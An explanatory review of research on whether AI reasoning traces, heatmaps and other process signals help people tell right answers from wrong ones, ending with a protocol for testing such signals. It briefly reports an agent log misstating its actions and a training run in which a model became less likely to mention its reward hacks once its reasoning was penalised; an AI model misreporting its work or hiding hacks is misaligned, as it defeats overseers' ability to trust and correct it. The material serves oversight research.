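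Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and readers accept 30 of each before seeing its reasoning. If they accept 40 of each afterward, agreement has risen from 60% to 80%, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they instead accept 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, agreement is still 60%, but they are better at telling them apart. Only the second result shows that readers learned something about correctness from the trace.

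### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Three older models answered exam and trivia questions and explained their choices. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information that the explanations did not convey.

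In a second experiment, people saw a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The more text they saw, the more confident they were. But their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

Most of these people could not check the explanations against their own knowledge. When they rejected the model's answer to an exam question and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might learn more from a long explanation.

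### Full reasoning, summaries and arguments against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 on 125 high-school graduates, in groups of 25. Each person judged eight of the model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the questions themselves. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

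| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about the same share of wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

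The two-sided explanation's one advantage was that people accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters most when acting on a wrong answer has serious consequences. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so either format's improvement in helping people tell right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance. Even in the two best groups, only 60.4% of judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

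People's sense that a trace had helped them was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and when they didn't, 36% of the time. But the published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" reasoning were right, compared with about 44% of the others.

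Readability is also a poor guide to whether reasoning is useful to a model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace for questions about which events overlapped in time. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability. Traces built by a program from the relevant facts scored between 4.6 and 4.9, and people found them much less mentally demanding.

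Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of trace. For three of the four, training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy, while the program's readable, correct traces were among the least effective. The experiment can't show whether confusing reasoning is right more or less often than readable reasoning, because the researchers kept only the DeepSeek-R1 traces that ended in a right answer.

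### Catching a planted error

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured error detection, agreement and trust separately. A vision-language model judged whether the behaviour in a pictured situation was morally acceptable and explained why. Each of 800 people read one explanation, which the researchers had either left intact or altered to contain an error.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the model (1–7) |
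|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but missed most of the omissions. A contradiction is visible in the text, but readers can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in reasoning they had not altered.

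Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), and people who reported an error tended to rate both lower. Park and colleagues infer that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less closely. But people may also disagree with a verdict because they found a contradiction, which is a good reason to reject it.

Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. They had no clear effect on agreement or trust, so a study that measured only those two outcomes would have missed the change. Some of the reduction may be fewer false alarms, because the estimate also covers unaltered reasoning. The experiment also can't show whether people would spot a wrong answer, because moral questions often have no agreed right answer.

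### Heatmaps and biased models

By 2023, regulators were calling for medical AI to explain its predictions so that clinicians could catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

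| Model | Change without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they did not undo the harm done by the biased models.

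Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps did not look careful. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have warned clinicians that something was wrong. The failure was therefore partly in how people used the maps, whereas the earlier studies found that where an attention map focused gave little indication of whether the model was correct.

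Later research offers little evidence that heatmaps have solved this problem. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations from imaging models. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit. Both used methods designed for this purpose, and one presented contrasting explanations. In one study that found no benefit, clinicians accepted the model's prediction in 86% of the cases that researchers had deliberately made the model misclassify.

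The review also reports better decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but some of this benefit came from the predictions themselves. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. When researchers put a model with heatmaps into an emergency department, the 45 physicians there did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they involved few clinicians.

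A heatmap that looks wrong can also lead people to reject a right answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that a model correctly identified as malignant. Seven of the eight readers thought the model had focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The researchers chose this case because it was controversial, so it does not show how often this happens.

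### Did reasoning help radiologists?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

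Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless argue that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's mistakes.

Some of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the advice. It was no longer statistically significant when they compared only cases in which the advice was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, but this comparison left out cases where the format might have mattered most. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists,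 so the radiologists would have scored higher just by agreeing with it more often.

Step-by-step reasoning did much better than a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list adopted GPT-4's top suggestion 80% of the time when both the suggestion and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

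### Reviewing an agent's log

People who supervise an agent have to find its mistakes in a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task, with 12 people in each, using a web-browsing agent. In the first study, one person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

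The agent was also supposed to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the appetiser section. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the log listed only what the agent had done. People in Park and colleagues' experiment also had trouble noticing missing steps.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the log. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the requirements of the task. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

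For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old interface. With 12 participants, these estimates are rough, but they show why speed and confidence shouldn't be used as measures of accuracy.

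Programmers can have the same problem even when they can run their own checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted what they saw.

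### Changes that helped people catch mistakes

Interactive formats can help readers find errors in reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) reports that people detected 73.5% of errors in mathematical solutions when they read an ordinary chain of thought, 80.6% with an interactive version of it, and 85.6% with an interactive graph. These rates don't show whether people also marked more correct solutions as wrong.

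But more structure does not always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. They also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning in the formats they preferred. Nguyen's participants, by contrast, preferred the graph that helped them most. One possible reason is that Nguyen's formats were interactive, while Lim and colleagues mainly varied how the reasoning was organised.

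Making people more cautious does not necessarily make them rely on a model less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer about research papers to supporting evidence. People said they trusted the model less when they used the interface, but they did not rely on the model significantly less.

Steyvers and colleagues found a more direct way to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, by making the wording reflect the model's internal confidence. They selected the responses in which people had seen "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. People judged the correctness of these answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted with a better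 one.

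## Which process signals do predict correctness, and how can that be tested?

Reporting a model's confidence can help readers only if that confidence predicts whether its answers are right. The same is true of any other signal in a process trace. A log showing that a model requested a crop of an image may not predict correctness, because some models ignore their crops. Inspecting what the crop contains is more informative.

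### Scoring the crops

In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) used crops for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when a confidence score is high enough. They measured answer coverage, the share of questions the system can answer without exceeding a chosen error rate. For example, if the 40 highest-scoring answers out of 100 include two mistakes, and accepting any more would push the error rate above 5%, coverage at 5% error is 40%.

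In their system, one model answers the question and must supply crops as evidence. A much smaller model, the selector, then reads the question, image, reasoning, crops and answer. It estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops contain the relevant region, and whether the answer agrees with the crops. Each estimate lies between 0 and 1, and the system combines them:

confidence = 0.6 × (answer is right) + 0.3 × (crops contain the region) + 0.1 × (answer agrees with crops)

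Suppose the selector scores two answers 0.8 for correctness. The first comes with a crop that shows the evidence and supports the answer, and it scores 0.9 on each of the other two criteria. The second comes with a crop of a blank wall and scores 0.1 on each. Their confidence scores are 0.84 and 0.52, so a system with a cut-off of 0.7 would return only the first answer.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on PixelReasoner's answers to questions with known answers and marked evidence. A crop counted as well placed if it contained at least 75% of the marked region, so even a crop of the whole picture would pass. Another vision-language model judged whether the answer agreed with the crop, and people gave the same verdict in 92% of 200 cases.

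They then applied the selector, without further training, to stronger models and unfamiliar benchmarks. The comparison is with a selector of the same size that saw the same crops but learned only to predict whether the answer was right:

| Benchmark and error rate | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
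| HR-Bench 8K, 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (tables, diagrams, aerial images), 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz (blind people's photos and questions), 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models), 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

The 0.0% coverage for o3 on V* means that no useful cut-off gave a set of answers that was at least 95% correct. A few wrong answers near the top of the ranking can cause this, even if the ranking is reasonable overall. Since o3 answered 85.9% of these questions correctly, a perfect selector would have reached about 90% coverage, so SIEVES was far from the limit.

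Gemini 3 Pro's increase in coverage from 40.7% to 95.0% on V* is less impressive than it looks. The model answered 94.3% of the questions correctly, so its error rate was close to the 5% limit even without abstaining, and ranking a few mistakes differently could change coverage greatly. Asking an untrained vision-language model whether each answer was right gave 93.5% coverage, but this method reached at most 1.4% on the other four benchmarks.

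Rodriguez and Rohrbach report the lowest error rate at which at least one method covered 10% of a benchmark, which also favours the leading method. Averaged over seven error rates from 1% to 30%, coverage on V* rose from 61.0% to 70.8% for o3 and from 77.6% to 85.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, o3's average rose by only 0.9 points. PixelReasoner's average on HR-Bench 8K fell from 42.7% to 41.1%.

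Scoring the evidence mattered most on unfamiliar material. On questions like those in the training data, PixelReasoner's average coverage was about the same with all three scores (26.6%) as with the correctness score alone (26.7%). On the five unfamiliar benchmarks, adding the other two scores raised it from 24.1% to 27.0%. Using only the correctness and location scores also gave 27.0%, so checking whether the answer agreed with the crop added almost nothing there.

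In these results, a well-placed crop may predict a right answer without having influenced it. PixelReasoner was about as accurate when researchers replaced its crops with random ones, yet the selector learned from PixelReasoner's own crops. The crops can still be predictive because a model that can locate the relevant sign can often read it in the whole image too.

Coverage figures depend on finding the right cut-off, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested cut-offs chosen in advance on a separate set of questions. o3 gained one point for each right answer, lost two for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the correctness-only selector. Judging by its accuracy, o3 would have averaged about 7.5 by answering everything. The cut-offs were far too cautious on easier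 material. On HR-Bench 8K, SIEVES earned 18 points, while answering everything would have earned about 46.

Self-consistency competed well with SIEVES on some benchmarks. On V*, agreement among five answers gave 59.4% coverage at 5% error, averaged over the models tested, compared with 42.6% for SIEVES using one answer. SIEVES did better on MME-RealWorld-Lite and VizWiz, with about a fifth of the compute. Weighting each of the five answers by its SIEVES score worked best, raising coverage on V* to 69.2%.

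### What right and wrong reasoning look like

Researchers studying written reasoning have looked for features of the text that accompany right answers, because there is no crop to compare with an image. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) defines 28 elements of reasoning, such as logical coherence, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts. The researchers collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems, and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems. A language model scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2), and the researchers adjusted the average scores for length.

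| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluating overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People's reasoning was much less coherent when they were wrong, while the models' reasoning was almost as coherent as when they were right. People also spent more of their wrong attempts monitoring and controlling their own thinking (25% against 17%), partly because they remarked that they were bad at this kind of problem. Someone used to judging people by these signs would therefore miss many of a model's failures.

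Checking looks like a better sign of correctness in models, but these averages combine different kinds of problem. Li and colleagues found that models checked their work less on open-ended problems, such as case analyses, than on problems with definite answers. If models also failed more often on the open-ended problems, checking would seem to predict correctness even if checking made no difference on any single problem.

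Li and colleagues also told models to follow the order of steps most associated with success. This raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average across all problem types, so imitating successful reasoning did not reliably produce right answers.

### How difficulty can create a signal

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It writes short traces for 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, regardless of whether its answers are right.

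| Questions | Short traces right | Long traces right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Hard | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All | 390 of 500 (78%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Trace length predicts correctness only because easier questions tend to have shorter traces. Across all the questions, using shortness to predict a right answer gives an AUROC of 0.69. Within the easy questions or within the hard ones, the AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

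The length of a model's trace can depend on how hard the question is. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to match maps to street views, reports that Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on questions that people found harder. Features that sound more thoughtful than length can also depend on difficulty. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that models propose more hypotheses as mathematics problems get harder.

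A signal of difficulty can still be useful. If a school could check only half of the answers in the example, it would find 290 of the 400 mistakes by checking those with long traces, compared with an expected 200 by checking at random. The school doesn't need to know why length predicts mistakes, as long as it doesn't already know which questions are hard and the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same.

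The signal doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. It also becomes misleading when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. If 90% of the questions were hard, short traces would be right only 48% of the time, not the 78% the school expected, and long traces would be right 32% of the time.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Researchers can remove differences in difficulty by sampling several answers to one question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this with ten reasoning models, 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. They collected 16 traces per question from each model and measured each trace's length, the share of its text that reviewed earlier work, and its *failed-step fraction*:

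failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned lines of reasoning / all steps

If four of a trace's 16 steps belong to an approach the model gave up, its fraction of abandoned steps is 0.25. An abandoned step need not contain an error, and a trace with no abandoned steps can still end in a wrong answer. To count the steps, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a diagram and mark the abandoned branches. They then subtracted the question's average from each trace's measurements, so a trace of 9,000 characters counted as long if the question's traces averaged 6,000 and short if they averaged 15,000.

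Shorter traces and traces with less reviewing were generally more likely to end in a correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where it was more often correct when it reviewed more. A lower failed-step fraction was associated with correct answers in all ten models on both sets of questions. These associations were clearest on the harder mathematics problems.

Other within-question comparisons also link longer answers to errors. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong answers from two small models and found that the wrong ones were more than 5,500 tokens longer on average. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sorted each question's answers by length and found that shorter answers were more often right on the hardest mathematics problems.

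The direction of the relationship between trace length and correctness can differ on other tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that on hard coding tasks, some models succeeded more often when they took more steps, but the number of steps made little difference for others.

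Feng and colleagues also used the failed-step fraction to choose among 64 answers to each question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, choosing the answer with the lowest fraction improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice. This shows only that the fraction predicts correctness, although they describe it as causal evidence. It also doesn't show that choosing by the fraction is better than taking the most common answer, which is harder to beat than a random choice.

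Their editing experiment is better evidence of cause. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut out a failed branch, and let the model continue. When they removed the last failed branch, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 23.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% when they left it in. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 27.3% and 16.5%. Failed attempts seem to have influenced the models even after being abandoned. Because the experiment used only traces that had gone wrong, it doesn't show what removing failed branches would do to successful ones, where a failed attempt may have ruled out a mistake.

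Feng and colleagues' results on reviewing seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that correct traces contain more checking. But Li and colleagues pooled traces from different problems, while Feng and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem. A model might check its work most on the kinds of problem it handles well, yet review more than usual on a given problem when something has gone wrong.

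The value of reviewing also depends on when it happens. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that extending a trace with words such as "wait" improved accuracy if the model had not yet reached the right answer, and reduced it if the model had. An observer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which is the case. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), people who read long reasoning traces judged that few of the models' frequent reflections were effective.

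Word choice is no more dependable. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong answers while controlling for the question and the length of the trace. Wrong answers contained more hedging on one set of tasks, with no clear difference on another. Vocabulary was more varied in right answers on one set and less varied on the other.

### Confidence and probes on new tasks

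A model's token probabilities and internal activations might show uncertainty that its text does not. Althoubi (2026) compared these signals with agreement and length in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Eight model configurations, including two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, each answered 1,171 problems eight times.

Agreement was the strongest single signal. With reasoning on, its AUROC for the Qwen3 models was 0.92 to 0.94 on a familiar mathematics benchmark and 0.81 to 0.83 across four others. Length had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other benchmarks than on the familiar one in all eight configurations. The count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.81 for one model, but this fell to 0.47 when Althoubi removed the effect of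 length.

Multiple-choice questions limit any signal from the model itself, because it can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of a set of four-option questions. If it knew the answer to a share *K* of them and guessed the rest,

*K* + (1 − *K*)/4 = 0.386

so *K* is about 18%, and 53% of its right answers were lucky. Even a signal that perfectly identified the known answers would have an AUROC of only 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.74. Agreement scored 0.61, which is closer to the maximum than it first appears.

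Reasoning can also make agreement less informative. In the smaller Qwen3 model, two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The model made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but its mistakes were more likely to recur and look like consensus.

The probability a model gives its final answer is harder to interpret. When Althoubi combined six signals into one score, the best weight on this probability was positive for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning off and negative with reasoning on. Althoubi concludes that higher confidence predicts a wrong answer when reasoning is on. But a weight in a combined score shows only what the signal adds to the other five, so the probability could still predict right answers on its own. The combined score improved on agreement by an average of 0.012 AUROC across all five benchmarks, but there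 was no average gain on the four that weren't used to set its weights.

Althoubi then used the signals to weight the votes of the eight answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model significantly beat a simple majority vote. This is consistent with the benefit of weighting answers by SIEVES scores, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach used agreement to decide which questions to answer, while Althoubi tried to choose a better answer to each question. A signal that mainly reflects how hard a question is can help to decide when to abstain, but not which answer to choose.

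In Mann and colleagues' tests, hidden-state probes, which read a model's internal activations, reached AUROCs of up to 0.97 on simple questions about images. Probes do less well on long mathematical reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Qwen3 models and reached 0.81 on problems not used in training. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78, so the activations added little information beyond the text.

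Subhnil and colleagues also examined which failures the probe missed. They restarted the model from several points in each wrong trace to see how often it could still reach the right answer. In some traces, success remained possible throughout, but in others it became very unlikely after a particular step. For the larger model, the probe gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right in 47% of the recoverable traces and 81% of those ruined by a single step.

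A probe that read the same activations but was trained differently ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. No single probe located the step that ruined the answer better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone. A probe can therefore be useful for flagging an answer without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

Signals that change during reasoning can show when a model has settled on an answer. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) repeatedly inserted the marker that ends a model's reasoning and measured the model's uncertainty about the next token. Once this uncertainty stopped changing, further reasoning rarely improved accuracy, so stopping there used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. But a model can also settle on a wrong answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) predicted correctness from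 how a model's uncertainty changed throughout its reasoning. It reports strong predictions in mathematics and logic, although the patterns for right and wrong answers overlapped.

### A test protocol

Suppose a company uses a model to read totals on photographed receipts and wants to know whether good crops are a reason to trust the model's answers. The company could test this in six steps.

1. Label correctness independently. People who haven't seen the model's crops or reasoning should record the true totals, and a program should compare them with the model's answers. If a language model marks the answers and tends to favour short ones, length will seem to predict correctness because of the marker's mistakes. Unreadable answers need a separate category. Althoubi found that they tended to be longer, so counting them as wrong makes length look more informative than it is.

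2. Compare answers to the same question. The company should have the model read each receipt 16 times, then calculate how often a right answer has a better crop score than a wrong answer about the same receipt. Receipts that the model always reads correctly or always misreads drop out, so the company should report how many remain. It should also report the AUROC across all receipts, because that is the relevant figure for deciding which answers a person should check.

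3. Train a baseline that sees only the receipt, the question and the answer. It may catch mistakes by reading the total itself, and the trace deserves credit only for what it adds. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's main comparison, every trained selector also saw the written reasoning, so the results show the value of scoring the crops but not of the trace as a whole. A second baseline should use only length. The company should also decide beforehand how large an improvement would matter. Subhnil and colleagues required an AUROC gain of 0.05, which their correctness probe did not achieve over the text features.

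4. Intervene on the trace. If the company gives the selector random crops and its predictions don't get worse, it was not using the crops. Giving the *answering model* random crops tests something else, namely whether the crops affected its answers. Good crops could still predict right answers if they had no effect, but the company would then have less reason to expect the link to survive a change of model. For written reasoning, researchers can add text that should make no difference. *U-Space* (2026) reports an experiment that lengthened traces without adding relevant information, and some measures of uncertainty moved in opposite directions.

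5. Fix the cut-off, then test harder and unfamiliar cases, such as crumpled or handwritten receipts, and other models. A signal can rank answers well on new material while its cut-off fails. When Althoubi fitted a combined score on Gemma-3 models and applied it to Olmo-3 models, its AUROC was 0.84, close to the 0.87 of a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. But the average gap between the predicted and actual accuracy was 34 percentage points instead of 10. Small tests are also weak evidence of low error rates. If 60 accepted answers are all right, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 answers without a mistake.

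6. Retest after using the signal in training. If the company rewards the model for good crops, it may learn to supply them with wrong answers as well as right ones. In the training run where Google mistakenly let a penalty reach a model's written reasoning, the model similarly became less likely to mention its hacks. Even ordinary training can remove a signal. In *m2sv*, smaller models trained for the task became more accurate but wrote traces of nearly constant length, whatever the difficulty. A cut-off based on the length of their earlier traces would no longer have identified the hard questions.
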